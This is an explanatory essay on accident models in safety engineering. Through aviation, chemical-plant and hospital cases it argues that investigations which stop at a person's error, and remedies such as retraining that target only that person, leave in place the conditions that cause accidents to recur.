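# Why fixing the last human error does not stop accidents from recurring, and what systemic accident models offer instead

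## Causes, errors and remedies: the basic ideas

An accident model is a general account of what counts as a cause of an accident and how causes combine to do harm. Engineers, psychologists and investigators have proposed many since the 1930s. The older ones describe an accident as a sequence of events that ends in a person's error or the failure of a component. Systemic models, which mostly came later, treat an accident as a product of the whole system in which people work, including the equipment, procedures, managers and regulator. The choice of model matters in practice because an investigator who expects to find an error at the end of a sequence will usually find one, and will then recommend doing something about the person who made it.

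### Wheels and flaps

During the Second World War, American pilots repeatedly retracted the landing gear by mistake after landing safely. They meant to raise the flaps, the hinged wing panels that add lift and drag at low speed, but moved the control for the wheels instead, and the aircraft dropped onto its belly. Accident reports were citing "pilot error" more and more often at the time, according to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997). In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, got the job of finding out why crews of the P-47, B-17 and B-25 made this mistake so frequently.

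Chapanis looked at the cockpits and found the gear and flap controls side by side. In most cases they were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47, a transport, the controls were apart and worked in quite different ways, and copilots never pulled up the wheels after landing. This comparison is the main evidence against blaming carelessness, which would have had to affect the crews of some aircraft but not those of the C-47. As a wartime fix, several aircraft types got a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the gear control and a small wedge on the end of the flap control. According to Roscoe, crews of the modified aircraft stopped making the error.

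Roscoe wrote down this now-classic story half a century later, largely from memory, and gave no accident counts. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, tell it only about the B-17. Contributors to an aviation forum thread, *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, cite factory drawings and report that every B-17 from the E model onwards had a spring-loaded guard over the gear switch. They doubt that the popular version can be right for 1943. Both the thread and Roscoe's recollection are weak evidence. Later accidents confirm that pilots confuse these two controls, but it is much less certain how many wartime crashes the knobs prevented, and on which aircraft.

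Two psychologists at the same base, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, provided stronger evidence. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts that in 1947 they studied 460 errors in operating cockpit controls, gathered through interviews and written reports. About half were substitutions, in which the pilot used the wrong control. In a passage that Read and colleagues reproduce, Fitts and Jones, who put "pilot errors" in quotation marks, reported that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, whatever their experience or skill. They argued that better design and placement of the controls would reduce accidents substantially.

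Fitts and Jones did the same for instruments in a companion study, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). They accepted only first-hand accounts, given anonymously, of errors that pilots had made or watched someone else make. Of the 270 errors they collected, 36 were misreadings of the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Again, the errors were not confined to any one class of pilot or level of experience. Such accounts cannot show how often errors happen or prove that a redesign would work, but they make it hard to believe that the trouble lay in a few bad pilots. Fitts and Jones thought that most of the errors could be designed out, but only after much more research.

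Joseph Weitz tested shaped handles in an experiment reported in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, edited by Fitts (1947). People sat at a mock-up and pulled whichever handle matched a pattern of red and green lights. After a 90-second rest, some of them faced the same handles in new positions. When each handle had its own shape and colour, the difference between this group and one whose layout had stayed the same was 1.7 times its standard error, which was not significant. When all the handles looked alike, the difference was four times its standard error. Weitz then hid the handles behind a screen to simulate a dark cockpit. Moving them now hurt performance with both shaped and identical handles, although people with shaped handles still did better. Distinct shapes therefore help, but they do not fully make up for moving a control from where the operator expects it.

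### One accident and its vocabulary

A much later accident to a Beech Baron, a light twin-engined aircraft, almost exactly matches Weitz's finding. The operator had bought the aircraft, a 1984 model, two days earlier. The pilot had flown an older Baron for many years, and on the older models the gear and flap handles were the other way round. While the aircraft was on the ground, its nose wheel folded, followed by the main wheels. The pilot thought he might have moved the gear lever but did not recall doing so. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the pilot's inadvertent retraction of the gear and listed one factor, his "negative habit interference".

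Most of the terms that safety specialists use can be illustrated with this case. A loss is the harm that people want to prevent, here a damaged airframe and, in a worse accident, an injured crew. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable, here an aircraft standing on wheels that one movement of a hand can retract. A hazard does not always lead to a loss, and may exist for years without doing so.

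The proximate cause is the last act or event before the loss that an investigation names as causing it. The NTSB named the pilot's movement of the lever. A root cause is usually defined as an earlier cause whose removal would have prevented the accident. The reversed handles meet that definition, as does the absence of anything to stop the gear from folding under load. The decision to send up a pilot with years of the old habit and two days in the new aircraft may meet it too. The definition gives investigators no way to choose among these causes, which is awkward for root cause analysis, the family of methods they use to find root causes.

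A barrier is anything placed between a hazard and a loss. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch described two in a bulletin on another Baron, AAIB (2022). One is a system of pressure switches that keeps the gear from retracting until the aircraft has reached 61 knots and at least one engine is producing a set level of power. The other is a guard over the gear switch. Both were optional, and this Baron had neither.

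The last term, end-of-chain remedy, means a corrective measure that is aimed at the final act or event before the loss and leaves in place the conditions that produced it. Retraining or warning the Baron pilot would be an example. He might well never make the error again, but the next pilot to move from an old Baron to a new one would have the same habits and face the same reversed handles.

The wartime knobs were a better remedy than that because they changed what had misled the crews, but they had limits. In eleven of the 270 errors in the Aero Medical Laboratory study, someone mistook a hand movement for the signal to retract the landing gear, or confused that signal with another, such as the one for raising the flaps. A copilot who believes he has been told to raise the wheels will find the wheel-shaped knob by feel and pull it. A lock that holds the gear down at low speed prevents the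 loss whether the copilot confuses the controls or misunderstands the signal.

### What counts as an error

A human error is an action or omission that somebody judges, usually afterwards, to have departed from what was intended or required. That judgement depends on the situation. Hardly anyone would have called the Baron pilot's reach for the familiar place an error the day before, in the older aircraft, where the same movement raised the flaps.

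Psychologists, above all James Reason, classify errors and related acts by what the person intended. A slip is an action that does not go as intended, as when a pilot means to move the flaps but moves the landing gear. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows from a wrong belief or a bad plan. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or instruction, usually without intent to harm.

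One of the pilots' stories in Fitts includes both a violation and a mistake. An instructor told five cadets flying at 18,000 feet to descend to 10,000 before practising spins. One cadet violated this instruction by starting his spin at 18,000, meaning to practise on the way down. The aircraft was slow to recover. He had orders to bail out if a spin continued down to 3,000 feet, so when he misread the altimeter as 3,000 instead of 13,000, he jumped. Jumping was correct given what he believed. He came down by parachute, and the air force lost the aeroplane.

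The distinction is useful because the three respond to different remedies. Telling people to be careful does little to prevent slips, because nobody intends them and skilled people make them while attending to something else. Punishment might conceivably deter a violation, but it could not have helped the cadet read his altimeter.

### Chains and dominoes

Most investigations use an inherited model in which one event leads to another until something breaks. The best-known early version comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance company employee whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* first appeared in 1931. Heinrich compared an accident to a row of five dominoes, each of which knocks over the next. The first stands for a worker's ancestry and social surroundings, the second for a personal fault such as recklessness, the third for an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, the fourth for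 the accident and the fifth for the injury. Removing one domino keeps the later ones from falling, and Heinrich thought the third was the one to remove.

The chain picture is easy to teach, directs attention to what happened before the injury, and offers hope that one well-chosen change will be enough. Its weakness is that a list of events has no natural place for a condition that never changed. Written as a chain, the Baron accident starts when the aircraft lands and the pilot reaches for the flaps. His hand moves the gear lever instead, the wheels fold, and the airframe strikes the ground. Every link is true, but the chain leaves out the reversed handles, which had been in the cockpit since the aircraft was built.

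Heinrich also quantified the third domino, attributing 88 per cent of industrial accidents to unsafe acts and 10 per cent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and calling the remaining 2 per cent unavoidable. The evidence for these figures was weak. He worked from about 75,000 insurance claims and employers' records, many of which would have started as a supervisor's account of what a subordinate had done. He assigned each case to a single heading, although an accident can require both an unsafe act and an unsafe condition. Nobody can check his sorting, since the underlying files are not known to survive. Under such a scheme, every one of the wartime gear retractions would be classed as an unsafe act, and the similarity of the two controls would not appear in the total.

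Similar figures are still in use. Read and colleagues found that writers across the safety-critical industries commonly attribute between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents to human failure. A figure of 94 per cent circulates for American roads. It was originally the share of crashes that the federal road safety agency assigned to the driver, but people repeating it came to describe it as the share "caused by human error". These percentages may accurately reflect what investigators recorded on a form, but they don't show how many of the accidents a change of equipment would have prevented. People nevertheless cite them as a case for stricter rules or for replacing the human with a machine.

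The Baron shows how much the two kinds of answer can differ within a single agency. In its 1980 report *Design-Induced Landing Gear Retraction Accidents*, the NTSB reviewed all the inadvertent gear retractions from 1975 to 1978. Baron and Bonanza types made up a quarter of the light aircraft in question and had most of the accidents. The agency blamed four features of the cockpit: gear and flap knobs that felt too alike, non-standard positions for the two controls, a bar that obstructed the pilot's view and reach, and the lack of a guard or latch on the gear lever. It recommended inexpensive corrections. The reversed handles on the 1984 model appear to be one of them, a move to the standard layout. If so, a sound remedy created a new risk of error for anyone trained on the old layout.

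The accidents continued. A 1995 review by the pilots' association AOPA found that Baron pilots were nearly five times as likely as pilots of comparable aircraft to extend or retract the gear at the wrong time, and attributed this to both training and design. *Wrong lever results in bad landing* (General Aviation News, 2014) reports the NTSB's account of a Baron pilot in Atlanta who was practising landings and moved the gear lever when he meant to raise the flaps. The probable cause was again the pilot's inadvertent retraction of the gear.

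### Two questions

The Atlanta pilot did move the wrong lever, and the aircraft would have rolled on undamaged if he had not. That finding is a correct but incomplete explanation of this accident, and a poor guide to preventing the next one, which will involve a different pilot.

A full explanation of a crash may not help prevent another, because it may depend on something nobody can change, such as a bad night's sleep or a gust at the wrong moment. A good preventive measure may also require very little explanation of the crash. The pressure switches that the AAIB described hold the wheels down at low speed whether the pilot slipped, misread a signal or reached for where the flap lever used to be, so whoever fits them does not have to know which error occurred.

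## Why an explanation should not stop at human error or a root cause

The NTSB could have looked beyond the Baron pilot's action and the habit behind it to the reversed handles, or to the decision to send him up so soon. Each of those also has causes, and nothing about an accident determines where an investigator should stop looking for them.

The case against ending an explanation at human error or a root cause begins with that observation. It also relies on how hindsight affects judgement, how the act looked to the person who performed it, and what accident statistics count. Some of these points are much better supported than others.

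### Where investigators stop

The search for an accident's causes depends on a practical decision about when to stop. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run hazardous plants, called this a pragmatic "stop-rule" in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*. Nancy Leveson (2011) draws partly on his work in *Engineering a Safer World* to describe the rules that investigators follow, usually without stating them. They stop when they reach a familiar kind of event that people will accept as an explanation, a departure from some standard, or the first event for which they know a cure.

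Investigators also stop when they can't trace the causes any further back. Rasmussen thought this helped to explain why they so often name an operator, since it is hard to continue the search "through" a human being. An engineer can examine a cracked bolt under a microscope, but may have only the operator's recollection to explain a decision, and may not have even that if the operator died. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that some causes are more politically acceptable than others because they don't embarrass the organisation or its contractors. *Perspectives on Human Error* notes that the search tends to end at the person or group closest to the accident who could have acted differently.

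An investigation of the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, could have stopped at any of several events and called it the root cause. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that heats up violently on contact with it, and the escaping gas killed some 2,000 people on conservative estimates. The Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. A worker had washed out some pipes without inserting a slip blind, a disk that backs up the valves in case they leak. But as Leveson recounts, inserting the disk was the maintenance department's job, and the maintenance sheet did not mention it. A second-shift supervisor should have overseen the washing, but the company had cut that post to save money. It was cutting costs because demand for the chemical had fallen sharply after 1981. Union Carbide's lawyers argued that somebody had let the water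 in deliberately, but that would only replace the worker's mistake in the explanation and would not change the state of the plant.

Some organisations build a stopping rule into their definition of a root cause. A draft NASA procedure that Leveson quotes defines it as the first action or omission in the chain that the organisation could have controlled systematically, either through policy, practice and procedure or through "individual adherence" to them. Including individual adherence allows an investigator to stop at whoever broke a rule.

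Tracing events one step further back can change how an act is described, as well as how it is explained. In 1994 American fighters shot down a US Army helicopter over northern Iraq by mistake. The official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the radio frequency required in that airspace. According to an independent account that Leveson cites, the commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from the requirement because of a different safety concern, so the pilots were following orders when they did not switch.

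Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has co-written with Leveson, draws a more radical conclusion in *The Field Guide*, his handbook for investigators. He argues that there is no root or primary cause, because an accident requires several factors, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. That is a good reason to distrust the word "root", though some factors are still much easier to remove than others.

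### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

An investigator who asks why someone acted as they did already knows how things turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as the real one, so three of them received false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

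The English-speaking students who had read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and in all of them the people who had read an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which is worrying for accident investigation because a serious accident is unlikely on almost any given day.

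The outcome the students had read about also affected which facts they considered relevant. One line of the account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, Hebrew-speaking students who had read that the British won gave this line an average of 5.78, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.11. An investigator makes the same kind of judgement when choosing which details of a twelve-hour shift to include in a report.

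Raising a probability estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. As Fischhoff acknowledged, hearing that the Gurkhas won may teach a reader something about mountain warfare. His other two experiments address this. In one, he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who did not know it. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who did not know what had happened, and an outcome report raised the estimate by 8.7 points. This last task is close to that of an investigator, who has to judge what another person could have foreseen.

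The groups were small, mostly of about 20, and contained no investigators. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three replications of the 1975 study. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found the bias. The other two failed, and the report on a 2025 attempt concludes that the original experiment replicates poorly. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so the failures cast more doubt on Fischhoff's figure of 10.8 points than on the existence of the bias.

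Knowing how a decision turned out also distorts people's judgment of it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies in which undergraduates learned about choices other people had made under uncertainty, including medical decisions and gambles for money, and how each had turned out. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave higher ratings when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, so the outcome was no evidence of whether the choice had been careful.

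The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They registered their plan in advance, showed the good and bad outcomes to different people, and found the effect in the same direction. The evidence for outcome bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for Fischhoff's particular results.

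Baron and Hershey suspected that outcome bias arises partly because a bad result seems foreseeable in hindsight, which makes the decision seem poor. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found that hindsight bias and outcome bias had independent effects on how people evaluated decisions. If this holds for accidents, an investigator who carefully assesses what an operator could have foreseen may still judge the operator more harshly because people died.

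Operators who work from written procedures are particularly exposed to blame after an accident, according to Leveson and Dekker's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* (2014). When plant conditions do not match the procedure, an operator can adapt it or follow it. If things go badly, investigators will criticise him either way, for departing from the procedure or for following it too rigidly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, one of the operators' major mistakes was following the procedures the utility had given them.

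### How it looked at the time

Dekker counters hindsight by reconstructing the situation as it unfolded for the person in it. He relies on the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, their goals and the constraints they work under. Read and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people look for a course of action that is good enough, and seldom for the best one available.

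Leveson and Dekker apply the principle to an accident in which a tank of toxic chemical overflowed. The investigators had concluded that the evidence "should have been sufficient" to show the control-room operator that the tank was filling, but his instruments gave him no such evidence. He had ordered the valve to close, the control board showed it closed, and the flow meter showed no flow. The high-level alarm was silent because it had been out of order for months, which the operators did not know. The alarm for chemical in the air had not sounded either.

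When someone raised this with the investigators, they replied that he could have plotted the data on his console and spotted the trend. To do that, he would have had to open a special tool, which he had no reason to do, while he was dealing with a potentially dangerous alarm elsewhere in the plant.

The same investigators complained that they could find no clear reason why the operators took 31 minutes to respond once the alarm for chemical in the air did go off. In the next sentence they reported the operators' explanation, that earlier alarms had come from minor releases that did not require evacuation. The alarm sounded about once a month and had never been set off by a real emergency, so the operators went to look. Leveson and Dekker think management would have praised them for this on any other day. They suggest searching accident reports for phrases like "should have" and "could have",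 which judge people without explaining what they did.

They do not name the plant, so readers have only their side of the dispute. A deeper difficulty is that local rationality is an assumption the investigator makes at the start, and with enough context nearly any act can look reasonable, including a careless one. An investigator who assumes that people acted sensibly therefore still needs to find evidence that could show otherwise. The argument about the tank works because the instrument readings could have counted against the operator. If the flow meter had shown liquid running into the tank, his inaction would have needed another explanation, perhaps the second alarm or inattention.

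### What the percentages count

Leveson and Dekker accept that operators are blamed for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, but not that operators cause that share. Each accident counted as human error in the usual percentages is one where somebody decided to stop the explanation at a person, so the percentages do not measure causes, however many accidents they include.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson raises more specific objections to the usual figures of 70 to 80 per cent for accidents attributed to operator error. The less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to attribute it to the operator. Their records include operators' actions that did harm but seldom those that prevented it, so the errors can't be compared with the number of rescues. Operators often have to step in when a system has already reached its limits, in situations that designers did not anticipate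 and training did not cover, and investigators then unrealistically expect them to prevent harm in every emergency. Everyday practice nearly always differs a little from written procedure, as studies of nuclear operators have found, so an investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident can easily find one.

The US Air Force's history illustrates how much a finding of human error depends on having somebody to blame. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and attributed most of the accidents to pilots. In the 1950s, some engineers argued that safety had to be designed into an aircraft just as its strength was, but they had little success. The Air Force then began developing liquid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, which had no pilots, so their frequent explosions could not be attributed to pilot error. According to Leveson, the Air Force started to treat safety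 as a property of the whole system only then.

American railways had a similar problem in the nineteenth century. Workers had to step between wagons to couple them, and thousands died. Managers blamed negligence and said they could only tell the men to be more careful. Congress required automatic couplers in 1893, and by June 1896 *Scientific American* reported that the death rate had fallen by 35 per cent. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the fall is hard to reconcile with the managers' claim.

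These objections do not provide a better percentage. Leveson observes that thorough investigations of serious accidents almost always find other factors. This is probably true, but a thorough search would find other factors behind nearly any event. Someone who always traced accidents back to senior management could conclude that management causes 90 per cent of them, and that figure would have the same defect.

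### Root cause analysis and the five whys

Root cause analysis is the most common attempt to look beyond the last error. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a range of approaches and tools for establishing how and why an incident occurred, in order to prevent it and similar problems from recurring. Health services around the world have adopted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. After a serious incident, a hospital forms a team that collects records, interviews staff and writes an action plan.

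The simplest of the tools is the five whys, best known from Toyota's factories. The analyst asks why the accident happened, then asks why of each answer, as a rule of thumb five times, until he reaches something that looks fundamental. The method takes little effort and pushes people beyond their first answer, but at each step the analyst keeps only one answer and drops the others.

In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The crew had asked to approach the airport by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and a pilot typed R into the flight management system, the computer that helped them navigate. There, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and Rozo had to be spelled out in full. The aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for the keystroke, and two analysts using the five whys could easily stop at different ones.

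Suppose the first analyst keeps asking why. He finds that the aircraft turned because it was heading for the wrong beacon, and that it was heading there because the pilot had entered R. Nobody caught this because the pilot had not had the other pilot verify the entry, and he had not done so because the crew were rushing to start their descent. The analyst concludes that the root cause is poor discipline in the cockpit and recommends training in cross-checks.

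The second analyst starts in the same way but asks why the pilot entered R. The pilot did so because the approach chart marked Rozo with an R. The letter called up another beacon because the navigation database, which came from the same supplier as the chart, identified the beacons differently. The two differed because no single worldwide standard covered such databases. For this analyst, the root cause is a gap in international standards, and the remedy is a matter for regulators.

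Both analysts gave true answers. Their answers diverged when one asked why nobody caught the entry and the other asked why the pilot made it, and the five whys method doesn't specify which question to ask. Leveson thinks such a choice may reflect the analyst more than the accident, and that preventing another accident requires all seven explanations.

Peerally and colleagues examine how these methods work in hospitals. They begin with a patient who received the wrong lens during routine cataract surgery. Staff noticed promptly, and a second operation corrected the mistake. The analysis found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the operating room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's individual responsibility for choosing the lens, set up training, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks.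 None of these measures kept a second lens out of the room. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital picked the wrong lens himself and implanted it in another patient.

This is a single case, and it was chosen because it went badly. It introduces eight faults in root cause analysis. The first is the name, which implies a single root and encourages a simple linear story. Tools such as timelines and the five whys make this worse. Several of the other faults explain why a hospital's inquiry stops early. The team is usually local, lacks the skills of a professional accident investigator, and has a deadline of 60 days in Britain or 45 in the United States. Its members have to go on working with the people they interview. They may settle for a cause that suits everyone and leave out causes that the hospital has no power to change. Those often involve the makers of drugs and equipment,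 so the hospital where the incident happened is left with responsibility that many organisations share.

The remaining faults have more to do with what happens after the investigation. Teams tend to recommend measures such as reminders, which leave poor equipment unchanged, and hospitals carry out only some of the recommendations. The staff who reported the incident often do not hear the outcome. Each hospital studies its own incidents one at a time, so it misses patterns across many incidents. Managers promise an inquiry without blame, but disciplinary and legal proceedings continue as before, so staff are unsure what they can safely say.

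Only the complaint about the name applies to the idea of root cause analysis itself, and even that is partly about how people use the method. Peerally and colleagues want to keep the method, but with professional investigators, pooled analysis of many incidents and more work on finding hazards before anyone gets hurt.

### Replies to the critique

Practitioners can fairly object that a competent root cause analysis already looks for several causes, which Peerally and colleagues say is its purpose. When an analysis does this well, much of the critique applies only to its misleading name.

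A list of several causes can still be narrow. The Colombian investigators gave four causes for the Cali crash, all of them failings of the crew. One was that the pilots had not gone back to basic radio navigation when computer-assisted navigation "became confusing and demanded an excessive workload". The report listed the mismatch between the beacon names only as a contributory factor. In later litigation, an American jury assigned 75 per cent of the responsibility to the airline, 17 per cent to the supplier of the charts and database, and 8 per cent to the maker of the computer. These shares determine who pays, but an engineer can learn very little from them about what to change.

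Labels like "contributory" can also affect what gets fixed. In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents with the same type of aircraft had led to a modification of its flight control computers. Leveson reports that the modification was recommended rather than mandatory because nobody had labelled the computer problem a cause of those incidents. The airline decided to delay it until the computers next needed repair.

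Every inquiry also has to stop somewhere, because investigators have limited time and the evidence usually gets thinner as they move away from the accident. Remote causes cannot explain much by themselves, a weakness that critics of root cause analysis seldom discuss. Pressure to cut costs was present at Bhopal, for example, but it is present in most plants that never have a disaster.

Stopping at a cause one can fix is a sensible way to prevent the next accident, so Leveson goes too far in calling the choice of a first event arbitrary. But different people can fix different things. A hospital can print a poster but probably can't redesign a lens package, and an airline can train its crews but can't rename the world's beacons. Investigators who work for one of them will tend to find causes their employer can fix. It would help if they stated where they stopped and why, and passed the remaining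 causes to someone who can act on them.

A commentary printed with Fischhoff's reprint warns that hindsight bias can affect people who try to improve the whole system as well as people who hunt for errors, since both can overestimate how obvious the important information was. The manager who cut the supervisor's post at Bhopal did not know what would happen, so investigators should try as hard to reconstruct how that decision looked at the time as they do for the actions of the man who washed the pipes.

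The last objection is that some errors have no hidden logic for interviews to uncover, as when a tired person picks up the wrong lens. Human error can be both a symptom and a cause, although Leveson and Dekker write that systems thinking treats it as a symptom and not a cause. Without the keystroke, the aircraft near Cali would not have turned when it did. The critique also does not require every act to be blameless. Peerally and colleagues insist that blatant neglect should have consequences, though they leave those mostly to bodies other than the investigators.

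Even if all this is true, a plain slip is still a poor place for an explanation to stop, as the wartime cockpits showed. The 757's computer did not show the pilot that another beacon with the same letter was nearer than the one at the top of its list, so another pilot could have made the same choice just as easily.

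## End-of-chain remedies and the argument that they fail

When an investigation ends at one person's error, the employer usually retrains, warns or dismisses that person. Critics argue that the accident can then happen again. They are right about many such remedies, but some measures that act at the last moment can prevent a recurrence. A 2016 chemical accident in Kansas involved both kinds of measure.

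### The wrong pipe in Atchison

On 21 October 2016, a tanker driver brought sulfuric acid to the MGPI Processing plant in Atchison. At its unloading area, the plant received five chemicals through separate pipes, which it kept capped and padlocked between deliveries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Key Lessons for Preventing Inadvertent Mixing During Chemical Unloading Operations* (2017) reports that the operator on duty unlocked the acid pipe and went back indoors before the driver had connected his hose. The operator said he had pointed out the right pipe, but the driver denied this.

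The driver uncapped the first unlocked pipe he saw, which led to a tank of sodium hypochlorite, a concentrated bleach. A small metal ring was missing from that cap, so the padlock could not hold it shut. About 4,000 gallons of acid mixed with 5,850 gallons of bleach and gave off a cloud containing chlorine. More than 140 people sought medical attention, and the county advised 11,000 residents to stay indoors. In KMUW's *New Report Points Out Several Problems That Led To Chemical Release* (2018), one of the Board's investigators said the connections were too close together and too similar.

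### The argument

The argument against end-of-chain remedies is that they address one person or one act but leave in place the conditions that made the act likely. Those conditions can lead to the same loss through other people and other acts, so the risk stays close to what it was.

If the driver's employer had dismissed him and nobody had done anything else, the pipes would still have been close together and alike, the bleach cap would still have been open, and operators could still have gone indoors too soon. The driver had made only six of the company's many acid deliveries to the plant in the previous year. Another driver could have made the same connection or a different dangerous one. The Board listed nine of the ten possible pairs of the five chemicals as unsafe to mix.

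The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) makes the same case for hospitals (RCA2 stands for "root cause analysis and action"). According to this guide, if a well-meaning, well-trained person makes an error in their usual surroundings, something in the system made the error easier. Disciplining or retraining that person may make them less likely to repeat it, but does nothing about colleagues in similar circumstances. Retraining everyone is also unlikely to help much, according to the guide, because staff leave and people forget even a notorious accident.

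This reasoning assumes that the person was fairly typical. If he was drunk, or far more careless than his colleagues, removing him could remove much of the risk. The foundation leaves criminal acts, substance abuse and deliberately unsafe acts to a separate process, which should still look for faults in the system. Those categories don't include someone who is simply bad at the job. An investigator can't tell such a person from an unlucky one by a single error, and so needs to know how often others make the same error. Fitts and Jones had such evidence about pilots who confused their controls.

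Punishment can also do harm. In a passage that the foundation reproduces, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that disciplinary action gives "a false sense of confidence", because the organisation believes it has got rid of the problem. People under pressure to protect themselves or their organisation also report less openly, the panel added, so managers then know less about the hazard than they did before the accident.

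### An invented example

How much risk remains depends on the remedy. In an example with invented figures, ten nurses at a hospital together connect a tube to a port on a machine 10,000 times a year, sharing the task equally. They choose a wrong port once in every 1,000 attempts, or ten times a year, and are equally likely to pick any of the machine's five wrong ports. Somebody notices nine of the ten slips in time, so the expected harm is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one patient a year.

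| Remedy | Expected harms in the first year | In the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the nurse who slipped with someone equally prone to slips | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Retraining only the nurse who slipped | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Retraining all ten nurses | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Blocking one of the five wrong ports | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A tube that fits none of the wrong ports | near 0 | near 0 |

The retraining figures assume that a course halves slips at first and that this benefit then halves every six months. After t years, the reduction in slips, as a fraction of the old rate, is 0.5 × 4^(−t). Over the first year this averages 0.5 × (1 − 1/4) / ln 4, or about 0.27, which leaves 0.73 harms. In the second year the average reduction is a quarter as large, about 0.07. Repeating the course every six months would keep harms at about 0.64 a year, if it worked as well each time.

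In the first year, retraining everyone works better than blocking one port, but in the second it works worse. The figure of 0.8 is optimistic, because a nurse who finds one wrong port blocked may try another. The last remedy gets close to zero but may not reach it, because parts break and people find ways around them.

The hospital would have trouble using its own experience to tell these remedies apart. If it averaged one harm a year, about 37 per cent of years would pass without any by chance. Managers who had replaced the nurse and then had a quiet year might well conclude they had solved the problem.

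The four-step argument leaves out part of the sum, because harm depends on how many slips go uncaught as well as on how many people make. A further check that caught nine in ten of the remaining errors would cut the expected harm to 0.1 a year, even though it would come at the very end of the chain and leave the slip rate unchanged. The check would work that well only if the second checker missed errors independently of the first. Two people who read the same misleading label, or who rely on each other, will tend to miss the same errors.

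### Where a remedy acts and what it depends on

How late a remedy acts does not determine how strong it is, though people often treat late remedies as weak. The pressure switches on the Beech Baron are an end-of-chain remedy because they act on the last movement before the loss and leave the reversed handles where they are, but they do not depend on the pilot being careful.

MGPI eventually chose measures of this kind for Atchison. In April 2018 it told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that it had hired engineers to review the unloading area. Their review led the company to separate the connections, put up signs, give the pipes unique locks and fittings, and control the keys. A hose that fits only the acid pipe prevents the mix-up no matter who connects it.

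A measure can also act early and still be weak. Suppose the plant's managers had instead written a policy that operators must stay until the driver has connected his hose. The policy would be in place months before the next delivery, but it would work only if operators remembered it and were willing to stand outside at every delivery.

Physical equipment can depend on vigilance too. The padlocks at Atchison should have left only one pipe available to the driver, but that depended on somebody noticing that a ring was missing from a cap and replacing it. A special fitting only matches a hose to a pipe, so the hose would still connect if the supplier had filled the tanker with the wrong chemical.

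Wood and Wiegmann (2020), in *Beyond the corrective action hierarchy*, describe strong corrective actions as those that prevent errors and violations or reduce their consequences. An action can do either without changing how the organisation works. According to PSNet's summary of the article (2020), they propose a separate scale for how far an action changes the system. A special connector, for example, could score high for strength but low for systems change.

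The four-step argument therefore applies to remedies that cover only one person or one route. A remedy that depends on people's attention is also weak, because attention lapses wherever in the chain it is needed.

### The action hierarchy

The best-known ranking of remedies in health care is the action hierarchy. The patient safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, developed it in 2001, modelling it on a much older ranking of workplace controls from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The National Patient Safety Foundation adopted the hierarchy for RCA2. It has three levels, and *NCPS Patient Safety Intervention Hierarchy*, a version from the VA centre, defines the top level as "not reliant on individual memory/vigilance".

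The stronger actions include changes to a building, such as replacing a revolving door at the entrance with a sliding one so that fewer patients fall. They also include forcing functions, designs that make the wrong action impossible. RCA2's example is intravenous tubing that cannot connect to the inflatable sleeves patients wear on their legs. A hospital can also test devices with users before buying them, remove unnecessary steps from a process, or standardise on a single model of medication pump.

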